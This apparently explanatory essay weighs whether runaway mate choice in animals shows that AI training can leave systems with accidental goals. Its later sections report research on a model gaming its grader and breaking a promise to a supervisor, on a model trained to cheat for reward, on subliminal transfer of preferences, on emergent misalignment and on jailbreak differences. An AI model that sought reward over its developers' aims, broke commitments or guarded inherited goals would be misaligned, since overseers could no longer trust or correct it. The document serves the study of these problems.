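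For an AI system, feedback like Fisher's would require the standard of success to change along with the system's preferences. Some writers have looked for such feedback in sexual selection as a whole, which they treat as a mesa-optimizer that arose within natural selection. Each generation's choices determine which males and females the next generation can choose from, so mate choice shapes later mate choice. A program that learns a game by playing against copies of itself is similar, because its opponents improve as it does. On this view, natural selection favors animals that cope with their surroundings, while sexual selection favors animals that outdo one another.

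The comparison identifies a real source of feedback, but an individual peahen fits the label "mesa-optimizer" better than sexual selection does. Evolution shaped her, and she searches among males using a criterion other than fitness itself. Sexual selection fits the label poorly because it isn't a trained system with an objective, and mating success is already part of fitness, so there is no inner goal separate from the outer one.

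### Following the common taste

We can also treat mate choice as a decision problem, in which the best taste for one hen depends on what the others like. Suppose long-tailed sons are 20% less likely than plain ones to survive to breed, but those that survive get 1.5 times as many matings because other hens prefer long tails. A long-tailed son then leaves 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as many young as a plain one, so a hen should choose a long-tailed mate. If the other hens didn't care about tails, he would leave only 0.8 times as many, and she should choose a plain mate. Either taste is therefore worth following once it is common among the other hens.

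The hens would all do better, in one sense, without the taste for long tails. When every male has a long tail, none of them gains any matings over his rivals, and a fifth of the sons who would otherwise have survived die. But no hen can get out of this by changing her own taste, because her plain sons would be unpopular. (The average number of grandchildren need not fall, as long as enough males survive to fertilise every hen's eggs.)

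It's surprisingly hard to say what has gone wrong. Finding a mate is part of fitness, so we can't easily fault the hens for choosing attractiveness over "real" fitness, and it's difficult to draw a line between a male who builds a good nest and one who advertises himself well. Calling the taste bad because a group of hens could agree to drop it and prosper would also condemn most other competition within a species, such as fights between males, which don't depend on anyone's taste.

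This reading makes useless tastes look more stable than they are in Lande's model. Once a population reaches the line of equilibria, a hen with an unusual taste has sons who do as well as other hens' sons, so she gains nothing by conforming. The reading could apply to AI systems that select or score one another, but a network trained alone on a fixed measure has no other systems' preferences to match.

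### From ornaments to human minds

Empirical orthogonality is a claim about capable minds, so accidental human values would be better evidence for it than the useless tastes that evolution produced in peahens. Geoffrey Miller, who simulated wandering mate preferences with Peter Todd, suggested in 1993 that runaway selection drove the evolution of the human mind. If females of an ancestral species happened to like creative males, their children would have inherited both the creativity and the taste for it. That could explain why brain size tripled in about two million years.

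Miller later rejected this "runaway brain" theory. In *Precis of 'The mating mind'*, a summary of a 2000 book, Miller explains that Fisher's model of choosy females and showy males predicts large differences between the sexes. After correcting for body size, men's brains are only about 100 cubic centimetres larger than women's, and there is no apparent difference in general intelligence. Miller concluded that both sexes had chosen partners for mental ability, mainly because it indicated good genes. Brain growth depends on about half of all human genes, so harmful mutations in any of them could make a person less witty or inventive.

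Miller extends this account to morality. Generosity can be attractive because only people in good condition can give much away, and people in David Buss's survey of 37 cultures ranked kindness as the trait they most desired in a partner. Miller accepts that many different displays could have become stable fashions, but he argues that competition between groups would favour the groups whose fashions helped their members, so people would tend to admire generosity more than pure waste. If he is right, the outcome wasn't arbitrary, and human morality is weaker evidence for accidental goals than the variety of possible fashions suggests.

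Miller doesn't rule out chance. He says in the precis that human minds probably evolved through some mixture of runaway, indicators and psychological biases, and that sexual selection "rarely happens the same way twice".

In *Sexual selection and mate choice in evolutionary psychology*, the philosopher Chris Haufe (2007) criticizes Miller's arguments both for and against runaway. Miller had treated the variety of ornaments among related species as a sign of runaway's unpredictability, noting that no two of a dozen bowerbird species build the same style of bower. Haufe replies that every major model of sexual selection aims to explain such variety, including Grafen's model of honest signals, which excluded runaway. Miller had also argued that runaway couldn't explain the steady growth of the brain, because it has no tendency to make ornaments larger. Haufe answers that it has no tendency to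 prevent growth either, and that Fisher proposed it partly to explain why ornaments grow.

This leaves Miller's argument from the similarity of the sexes, which Haufe doesn't address. Haufe does use Kirkpatrick's model to challenge the assumption that females who prefer healthier males must eventually replace those who don't, although the model's result depends on the assumption that choosing a mate doesn't reduce a female's survival or fertility.

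Haufe's criticisms make runaway selection harder to dismiss as an explanation of human minds, but they aren't evidence that it happened. Haufe doubts that biologists can identify a past runaway from the traits it left behind, because the theory doesn't predict which traits it would produce. The claim that human values are accidents of mate choice therefore remains a conjecture, and the case for accidental AI goals is stronger without it.

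### What would follow for AI

If the argument is sound, it supports empirical orthogonality because it identifies a way realistic training could leave a capable system with a goal nobody chose. But it doesn't establish how often training produces accidental goals. In the example with two weights, each network's two starting weights differed by 0.6, and the trained networks gave very different ratings to replies that please without helping. If the starting weights never differed by more than 0.1, every trained network would rate such replies between 0.45 and 0.55. The line of perfect solutions is the same in both cases, so its existence doesn't show how widely trained systems will spread along it.

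## The case against carrying the lesson over to AI

A critic can accept everything biologists have found about useless mate preferences and still deny that we can learn much about AI from it. Training may lack the process that exaggerates preferences in animals, or a peahen's preference may not be comparable to a goal. The objections range from ones that would barely weaken the argument if correct to ones that would defeat it almost entirely.

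### The missing genetic link

Fisher's runaway depends on the genetic correlation between taste and ornament, so a change in one brings a change in the other. Ordinary AI training has no such link (in Lande's terms, G_mf is zero). Developers often use a reward model, a separate trained system that scores the AI model's outputs, and its parameters stay fixed while the AI model's change. If the AI model learns to flatter, the reward model doesn't score flattery any higher than before.

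In March 2026 Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* made a similar argument about the market for AI models. Its example from mate choice is women who prefer "cads", or men who sleep around. A cad is a bad partner, but his sons may sleep around too, so the woman's genes can spread even though the choice makes her life worse. People who buy access to an AI model have no such reason to choose badly. They come back if the model pleased them, and their money helps its developer make more like it. According to the post, this should favour usefulness, and also sycophancy, but nothing comparable to the preference for cads. The main exception is armies, which want obedient models and may use them to kill, though the danger there would come from the people giving the orders.

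That seems right for people who buy a model for their own use, but it's less clear for a company that builds a product on somebody else's model. The company gains by choosing a model its customers will like, even if its engineers think another is better, much as a hen gains from a mate whose sons other hens will like. Sycophancy is also a bigger concession than it looks, because a sycophantic model pleases people without helping them, which is what the second network in the two-weight example had mostly learned to value. So a market can favour an unintended goal without any equivalent of the cad.

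In some kinds of training, the evaluator and the model change together. Developers may retrain the reward model on ratings of the latest model's replies by people who have got used to its style. The same is true when a program learns by playing against itself. The closest parallel to Fisher's genetic correlation is a single network that both writes replies and judges them, because the same parameters affect both abilities. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that developers already have language models rewrite texts and then train models on the results. Pope thinks the risks are manageable but warns of "strange feedback loops" that could take a system away from human values.

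A small change to the earlier equations shows how much feedback a runaway would need. Let z be the amount of flattery in a model's replies and m the amount the evaluator likes best. Accuracy pulls flattery back towards zero, so the net force on z is

D = b(m − z) − cz

Suppose that each time z rises by one unit, retraining raises m by r units. Both D and z then stop changing when

z = b·m₀ / (b + c − br)

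where m₀ is the evaluator's initial ideal and the model starts with no flattery. With b = 0.2, c = 0.1 and m₀ = 1, the results are as follows.

| Shift in the evaluator's ideal for each unit of flattery (r) | Final flattery (z) | Evaluator's final ideal (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed evaluator) | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.25 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 or more | No limit | No limit |

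If an evaluator's ideal moves only as far as the model does (r = 1), the final amount of flattery triples but doesn't run away. A runaway requires the ideal to move 1.5 times as far as the model. This condition is hard to meet, so even training with feedback will often stabilize.

The objection therefore succeeds against most claims that AI goals will run away. But the argument about accidental goals depends only on there being a range of equally good resting points, not on a runaway. The two-weight network had such a range even though its measure of error never changed.

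### Developers as breeders

*The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, compares AI development with domestication rather than with evolution in the wild, because AI developers decide what to reward, whereas nobody directs the evolution of wild animals. The paper answers Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who argued in 2023 that natural selection would make AI systems selfish and power-seeking. Hendrycks argued that competing AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents in these respects.

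Boudry and Friederich reply that these conditions are only a minimum, and that a process can meet them and still differ greatly from evolution in the wild. AI developers borrow ideas from one another, so one system can have many "parents". They can replace a whole design at once instead of waiting for small random changes to add up. Most importantly, they have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. Even in a fiercely competitive market, people with foresight can select for docility and obedience. Boudry's talk for the Foresight Institute, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, gives the example of dogs, which people bred to be friendly.

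The comparison holds only while people control the breeding. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) describes Darwinian selection as a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as much as in living things. Boudry finds it strange that people worried about AI pay less attention to selection than to the idea that intelligent systems will seek power as a means to almost any goal, which rests on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation.

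Domestication offers less protection against accidental goals than against selfishness, though. Breeders control which animals reproduce, but they also get any other traits inherited along with the one they chose. For example, when experimenters bred stalk-eyed flies from males with short eye spans, the females came to prefer short eye spans instead of long ones.

Breeders can at least correct a mistake once they notice it. In the two-weight example, suppose the developers discover that the second network values flattery. They add replies that please without helping to the training data, with a target rating of zero. The error becomes

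error = (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₂²

which is zero only when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. With enough training, both networks end up there, regardless of their starting weights. One well-chosen kind of example has replaced the line of perfect solutions with a single point, much as a cost of choosing does in Lande's model.

But the developers had to think of flattery before they could train against it. Suppose a network adds up 100 weighted features in the same way. Each new kind of training example fixes at most one combination of the weights, so 60 kinds of example leave at least 40 combinations free. Most of these may never matter, but the developers don't know which ones will. The breeding comparison is therefore a good reason to expect fewer accidental goals than evolution produces, especially those that show up in testing, but a weaker reason to expect none.

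### Whether evolution had a target to miss

Some critics argue that genetic fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, whatever the trait is, and was never a target. They are answering writers who use evolution as a warning about AI. These writers often say that evolution optimized humans for fitness and failed, since people use contraception and most men don't try to father as many children as they can.

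Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths lets every pale moth breed but only half of the dark ones, and each moth that breeds leaves four offspring. Pale moths have a fitness of 4 and dark moths a fitness of 2. The next year the breeder prefers dark moths, and the two numbers swap. In both years the fitter moths become more common, but the breeder selected for colour, not fitness. Natural selection works the same way when soot darkens the trees and birds start to miss the dark moths instead of the pale ones.

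On this view, we should compare people with the particular traits that selection favoured. Our ancestors did well if they liked sex, cared for their children, and wanted food and status, and people today still have these desires. Birth control is also less of a break with the past than it seems, because some foraging societies limited family size by infanticide or neglect. AI developers can reward the same thing throughout training, whereas natural selection favours different things over time, so the critics expect a trained system to stay closer to what its developers selected.

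One reply is that the same reasoning applies to gradient descent. Each step reduces the error only on the current batch of examples, and the next batch may push the parameters another way. If fitness is only a summary of many local pressures, so is the developers' overall measure of error. Another reply is that people now understand what would spread their genes. A man could have hundreds of children by donating sperm, with little effort, yet hardly any men want to. Whatever we call fitness, an intelligent creature can understand the process that shaped it without adopting that process's criterion as its own goal.

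The critics are right that "evolution wanted one thing and got another" is misleading, but the argument from mate choice never depended on that description. Their account fits useless tastes least well. On Lande's line of equilibria, selection doesn't favour any particular preference, so we can't explain a hen's taste by saying that she still has what selection gave her.

### Two very different optimizers

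Pope objects to the whole comparison with evolution. In the essay, Pope mainly disputes the "sharp left turn", the prediction that an AI system's abilities will suddenly increase and the methods for keeping it safe will stop working. People who predict this often point out that human abilities grew rapidly in a few thousand years after evolving slowly for millions.

Pope attributes the rapid growth in human abilities to culture, which let people pass on some of what they learned. For most of animal history, that learning was lost at death. Evolution changes genes once a generation, while a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers don't put a system through billions of updates, delete it and then make one small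 change to its design, so they can't get a similar speedup by preserving learning that was previously lost.

The same difference affects the argument about goals. Each person's brain starts learning afresh in the environment they are born into, so people today did not learn on the savannah and then move to a city. Pope therefore treats ancient and modern people as separate training runs, and thinks the differences in their behaviour are weak evidence about what a single trained network will do in a new situation.

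To show when a comparison is worth making, Pope imagines a car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing from the explosions, because they don't use landmines. Likewise, if we know what caused an outcome in evolution, and AI training lacks that cause, we should stop citing the outcome as evidence about AI. Pope claims that human history supports neither optimists nor pessimists, and *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* rightly notes that he isn't trying to draw an optimistic lesson from it.

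Steven Byrnes, answering a question in *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, agrees that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm rather than a finished mind. Byrnes still thinks evolution is a fair example of the general point that a system that learns from a reward need not have that reward as its goal, or even know what the reward is. But other examples would make the point just as well.

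Pope's test gives a mixed result for mate preferences. Fisher's runaway fails the test because it was caused by genetic correlation, and most training has nothing like that. The line of equilibria passes because a network, like a population, can have several equally good solutions. Pope's point about learning within a lifetime also applies less to animals with largely inborn preferences than to people. But once researchers have found equally good solutions in networks, they can study those directly, and the peahen serves as an illustration rather than as evidence.

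Yudkowsky and Soares also emphasise how much the two processes differ, but they conclude that the differences make AI more dangerous. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an essay on their book's website, they start from the size of the human genome. Its 3 billion DNA bases hold about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and natural selection had to fit the instructions for a whole brain into that. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. Genes can't hold a complete guide to faking friendship in every situation, so the simplest solution was to build people who really were good friends.

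Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, so its results don't have to fit in a genome. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, take up about a thousand times as much space as the human genome when stored at two bytes each. A network of that size can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so it could learn how a friend would talk without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even evolution probably wouldn't produce human values again if it started over from something like a jellyfish.

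The extra room doesn't clearly make accidental goals more likely to do harm. It gives a network more ways to fit the same training data, which widens the range of goals it could end up with. But it also lets the network learn finer distinctions, such as that between helping and flattering, when developers provide examples of them. *Deep Differences* acknowledges that gradient descent still has some bias towards simple solutions, and it advises care with biological analogies.

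So both sides agree that we can't infer an AI system's values from the results of evolution, but they disagree about what to expect instead. Yudkowsky and Soares expect strange values by default, since AI systems lack whatever produced human kindness. Pope prefers to extrapolate from existing AI systems. He lists eight ways of aligning language models and eleven recent improvements in their capabilities, and predicts that none of the 88 possible pairs will interfere catastrophically. Researchers can test that prediction without relying on evidence from sexual selection.

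### Selection against pointless goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, directly disputes the conclusion. It rejects empirical orthogonality, arguing that among systems that improve themselves and compete, those with goals that serve intelligence itself will tend to win. It still accepts that a brilliant mind devoted to making paperclips is possible, and that great intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness.

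A pointless goal uses up computing power. A system that wants paperclips has to keep a stable idea of what a paperclip is while its understanding of physics changes completely. It has to keep wanting them after working out that the goal is an accident of its training. It must also reject changes to itself that would make its motives more useful, and defend itself against rivals without this burden. The author claims that these demands will eventually decide the competition, even if each one is manageable.

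How long that takes depends on the size of the burden. Suppose a system that cares only about increasing its abilities grows by 10% per period, while a paperclip-maker spends a hundredth of its effort on looking after its goal and grows by 9.9%. After 100 periods, the first system will have grown only about 1.1 times as much as its rival. After 1,000, it will have grown about 2.5 times as much, so a paperclip-maker that started three times as large would still be ahead. A small disadvantage can take a very long time to matter, as with costly choice in Lande's model.

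The burden might also be close to zero. A paperclip-maker can pursue knowledge and power to make paperclips later, and until then behave exactly like a system that values knowledge and power for their own sake. The essay concedes that the behaviour would be the same but doubts that such a goal would survive repeated reflection and self-modification. One commenter doubted that competition favours intelligence at all, since ants thrive with little of it and vast numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might beat a few brilliant ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future.

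The essay argues that a simple drive broadens when it belongs to an intelligent creature. Human beings are an obvious counterexample, because we have kept our taste for sugar and sex. The essay accepts this but points out that people also build particle colliders and rockets. One could object that a rocket is just a peacock's tail, a display of status with modern technology. The essay answers that this is "exactly the point", because an urge to explore the next valley has become an urge to map the universe.

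But a drive can become broader and still be just as accidental. If people explore space because their ancestors happened to be curious, a species with a different history might have used the same intelligence for something else. One of the essay's own examples is people who ruin their lives over chess, a goal that selection would hardly favour for making them more capable.

The essay describes lock-in as the strongest objection to its view. A system with a pointless goal might only need to win once, if it could then prevent any rival from appearing. The essay answers that permanent control would be extremely difficult. The winner would have to repair itself, police its own descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee, and these tasks would keep rewarding intelligence. That may be so, but a system can get more intelligent and still use its spare resources for paperclips if it has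 no competitors to take advantage of the waste.

*No Strong Orthogonality* lists findings that would count against it. Its argument would be weaker if more capable models kept their exact training targets even as their understanding of the world changed, or if systems that could modify themselves protected whatever goals they had inherited. It would also be weaker if systems with narrow goals regularly beat systems that pursued intelligence, or if reflection didn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or in AI. An early and lasting victory by a system with a pointless goal would make the view much less comforting.

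The title is a little misleading, because "strong orthogonality" usually means that an intelligent agent can pursue a given goal with no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself, as Jessica Taylor explains in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. Showing which agents win a competition wouldn't refute that. Taylor also says that some combinations of intelligence and goals may be far more natural than others, which is a more modest claim than that all goals lead towards intelligence.

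Even if the essay is right, it offers little reassurance. According to the essay, the winning systems are unlikely to care about people, and most of the near-term danger comes from powerful systems that don't reflect at all. This kind of competition would come too late to remove accidental goals from those systems.

### Whether a peahen has a goal

A mating preference may not be comparable to a goal in the first place. An agent with a final goal, in Bostrom's sense, makes plans to achieve it. A peahen looks at a few males, responds more to one than to the others, and mates with him. Nobody has shown that she wants there to be more long trains. She doesn't guard chicks because they will grow long trains or work out how to make a short train longer, and her response to trains isn't known to affect how she finds food or avoids foxes.

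Many of the experiments measured simple responses, such as which loudspeaker a frog approached or how strongly a network responded to an image. Odd responses of this kind may be common in any system that has to recognise things, but it doesn't follow that odd final goals are common in systems that plan.

The best counterargument is that a planner needs some way of rating outcomes, and a narrow response can supply it. Suppose an AI system considers many possible replies and gives the one that the two-weight network rates highest. Both networks give a rating of 1 to a reply that helps by one unit and pleases by one unit. If another reply doesn't help at all but pleases three times as much, the first network (w₂ = 0.2) rates it 0.6, so the system gives the helpful reply. The second network (w₂ = 0.8) rates it 2.4, so the system flatters. With a wider search, the first network fails too, because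 it gives a higher rating to any useless reply that pleases more than five times as much as the helpful one.

A peahen can only choose among the males in front of her, and none of them has a train ten times the normal length. Her taste does little harm partly because she has so few options. People have more options, and their response to potential mates can shape long and complicated plans, such as moving to another city or taking up the guitar to attract a partner.

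This reply shows how a stray response could come to act like a goal, but mate-choice research doesn't show how often this happens. A more capable system might override its stray responses, as people do when they decide not to eat a cake they want. Biologists can't settle this by studying peahens, because peahens mostly don't turn their responses into plans.

### How much each objection would remove

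The table ranks the objections by how much of the argument would go if each were completely right, starting with the most damaging.

| Objection | What it would remove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and reflection eliminate pointless goals | The conclusion itself, in the long run | Accidental goals in systems that don't reflect or face no rivals |
| Evolution and gradient descent differ too much | All evidence from evolution, including human desires | Direct evidence from neural networks |
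| A mate preference isn't a goal | The evidence from mate choice | Evidence from human desires and from networks |
| Developers are more like breeders | Accidental goals that developers notice and correct | Goals that show up only in untested situations |
| Training lacks Fisher's genetic link | Runaway goals in most training | Initial differences that training preserves |
| Fitness isn't a target | The claim that evolution failed at its task | Nearly all of the argument |

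The objection most likely to be right is that AI training has no counterpart to the genetic link, since anyone can check whether an evaluator changes during training. But this objection rules out only the runaway process. The claim that competition eliminates pointless goals would do the most damage if it were right, but it depends on predictions about systems that don't yet exist. Pope's point and the doubt about whether peahens have goals together do the most to weaken the case from mate choice. AI systems could still acquire accidental goals, but the evidence would have to come from experiments on trained networks rather than from animals.

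## Whether today's AI models acquire accidental preferences that last

Trained networks are easier to study than peahens because researchers can retrain a network, inspect its training data and test it in any situation they like. A preference here is just a stable tendency to produce or choose one thing rather than another. A model's preference would support the argument about accidental goals only if its developers didn't intend it, another training run might not have produced it, it survived further training, and it worked as a goal rather than only a habit.

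### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT complained that its new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked the investigators to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model used the words in metaphors, where they did little harm, so the increases didn't cause much alarm.

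Goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the "Nerdy" one came with instructions to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI also examined answers from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens whatever earns a high score. It compared answers that used creature words with answers to the same task that didn't. One score, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it tended to be higher for the answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

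That score applied only under the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions of creatures became more common under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without them, presumably because the same parameters produce both. Some of the model's outputs then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

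A calculation with invented numbers shows how reusing outputs can feed a habit. Suppose human-written examples mention goblins once per 10,000 answers, half of each model's examples come from its predecessor, and the reward makes a model mention goblins 1.5 times as often as its examples do. If g is the number of mentions per 10,000 answers, then

next g = 1.5 × (0.5 + 0.5g)

and g levels off at 3. If 80% of the examples come from the predecessor, the equation becomes

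next g = 1.5 × (0.2 + 0.8g)

and g keeps growing until goblins are everywhere. Removing the reward at that point doesn't end the habit immediately, because the excess over the human rate shrinks by only a fifth with each new model.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and mentions of creatures rose again even though the model never had a Nerdy personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding tool, not to talk about such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

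The goblins were unintended, and they lasted through several versions of the model. It is harder to say whether they were also an accident, because OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model to see if the same reward would have produced wizards instead. Nothing suggests that mentioning goblins was a goal. A model with that goal would steer conversations towards goblins or try to get around the Codex instruction, whereas these models mostly used the word where some metaphor would have fitted anyway. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin, but it may just have been a bad drawing.

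### How far the goblins resemble Fisher's process

| Fisher's process | The goblin case |
|---|---|
| Hens favour long tails | A reward for playfulness favoured creature words |
| Sons inherit long tails | Later models learned from earlier models' outputs |
| Daughters inherit the taste for long tails | OpenAI reports no change in the reward |
| Taste and tail drive each other further | Mentions rose, apparently without any change in the reward |

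In runaway selection, the preference grows along with the ornament, and there is no sign that the preference grew in this case. The goblins look more like the orange spots of male guppies, which exploit an attraction to orange that probably evolved for finding fruit. OpenAI's reward was meant to encourage a playful style, and creature metaphors happened to trigger it.

Other reward models have biases that training could exploit in the same way. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models in *One Bias After Another* and found continuing problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as a bias towards the styles of particular models.

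The missing step could have occurred through preference data, the comparisons between answers from which reward models learn. OpenAI notes that developers may also reuse outputs as this kind of data. If answers with goblins won those comparisons, the next reward model could learn to reward goblins too. But OpenAI mentions only supervised fine-tuning when it describes the feedback loop.

The way OpenAI reduced the habit supports comparing AI developers to breeders, who can correct an unwanted trait once they notice it. But mentions of goblins are very easy to notice, and anyone can count how often the word appears. Users would be much less likely to notice and report a preference that affected only a few unusual decisions.

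### Likings that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preference by training on its outputs, even when those outputs don't mention the preference. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats or owls, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They then train a "student" model on only the answers that contain nothing but numbers. The student never sees the instruction, but when researchers ask for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the teacher's.

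In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the teacher's preference passed to the student only if both started from the same model or from closely matched ones. A toy example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a network's number output is w₁ + w₂, its liking for owls is w₂, and both weights start at zero. Training the teacher to like owls raises its w₂ to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to copy that output. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so each ends at 0.5, and the student acquires half the teacher's liking for owls from numbers alone. In an unrelated network, the weights play different roles, and the liking for owls might be w₁ − w₂. That student would learn the same number output, but its liking for owls would stay at zero because both weights would change equally.

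More recent work found that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary, but makes the effect far stronger. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small models that differed in their random starting parameters, the order of their training data, or both. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any comparison student did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When both the starting parameters and the data order differed, 19% did, with a median increase of only 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen, though an effect of less than a point would be easy to miss.

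Part of the signal is how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only those frequencies. The new lists still passed on between 40% and 92% of the preference in the Pythia family of models, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo models.

The preferences students acquire can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students with the model's standard opening instruction, which tells the model that it is Qwen. In one setting, the students mentioned wolves in 50% of their answers with that instruction and 13% without it, compared with a baseline of 9%. Transfer also disappeared when Nief and colleagues retrained all the model's parameters instead of a small added set, although Tang and colleagues found transfer with full retraining.

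In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how long such a preference lasts by passing a liking for owls through ten generations of a model. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers its predecessor produced. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The first teacher mentioned them in every answer, its student in 55.6% and the tenth generation in 21.1%. After the first step, the rate fell by about a tenth per generation. These rates are averages for three chains, two of which Vo and colleagues chose because the teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so the preference might fade faster in a typical chain.

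When Vo and colleagues removed the standard opening instruction, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the teacher's direction. A developer who saw no mention of owls in testing could wrongly conclude that the preference had gone.

The researchers gave the teachers these preferences on purpose, so the experiments show how an unintended preference could spread but not how one arises. A student's starting point does affect what it learns from the same numbers, much as Phelps and Ryan's networks kept traces of their ancestry.

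### Telling a goal from a habit

Several goals can fit the same training equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a video game, with a coin at the end of each level. Getting the coin and moving right therefore earned the same reward during training. When researchers then moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

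Researchers can't test what a language model is pursuing just by moving a coin. A model may write good code to help the user or to be rewarded by the grader, the system that scores its work, and these motives look alike during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to distinguish the two motives by changing what the model believes about the grader.

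They trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward coding style A while the company's leadership prefers style B. For the other copy, the documents implied the reverse. The researchers then measured

grader gap = (use of A when the grader wants A) − (use of A when the grader wants B)

where the leadership always wants the opposite of what the grader wants. If the first copy uses A in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that sides with the leadership has a negative gap. A model that always writes in style A out of habit has a gap of zero, because its behaviour doesn't depend on what anybody wants.

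Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed much closer to zero. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool, then found that it needed the tool. What the model believed graders rewarded affected whether it kept the promise far more late in training than earlier.

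As a check, they measured a model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. Its grader gap in one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Reward-seeking is much closer to a goal than a fondness for goblins is, because the model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what will succeed. Although reward-seeking is unintended, it doesn't look like much of an accident, since reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the grader scores highly, and models from several companies have reasoned explicitly about graders during training. Højmark and colleagues measured repeated stages of one OpenAI run, so their study can't show how much the result would vary between runs. Their method also doesn't distinguish between valuing the grader's approval for its own sake and valuing it as a means to something else.

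Reward-seeking may be hard to remove. While a grader is watching, a model that seeks reward can behave exactly like one that shares its developers' aims, so punishing its bad behaviour may only teach it more about what graders reward.

### Whether another run would give the same preference

The random seed is a number that determines the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Researchers can repeat a run with a different seed and keep everything else the same.

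In at least one case, the random seed used in training changed what an agent pursued. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a repeat of an experiment in which an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. In new mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem, the agent usually went for the gem, so it had apparently learned to follow colour. But training with a different seed could produce an agent that followed shape. This is good evidence that the goal depended on chance, though the agent was very simple.

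Random seeds affect language models too. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that models with the same data and safety training differed noticeably in which manipulative prompts got past their safeguards if their initial training had used different seeds. The correlation between these models was 0.81, compared with 0.98 for copies that shared the initial training.

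Other side effects of training seem more repeatable. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that when developers trained a Korean model to answer in a particular style, the share of stereotyped answers rose with all three random seeds, by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. Only the largest increase was clearly more than chance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) examined models that start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on bad advice, such as risky financial tips. Changing how quickly the model learned at different stages of training made little difference to this behavior.

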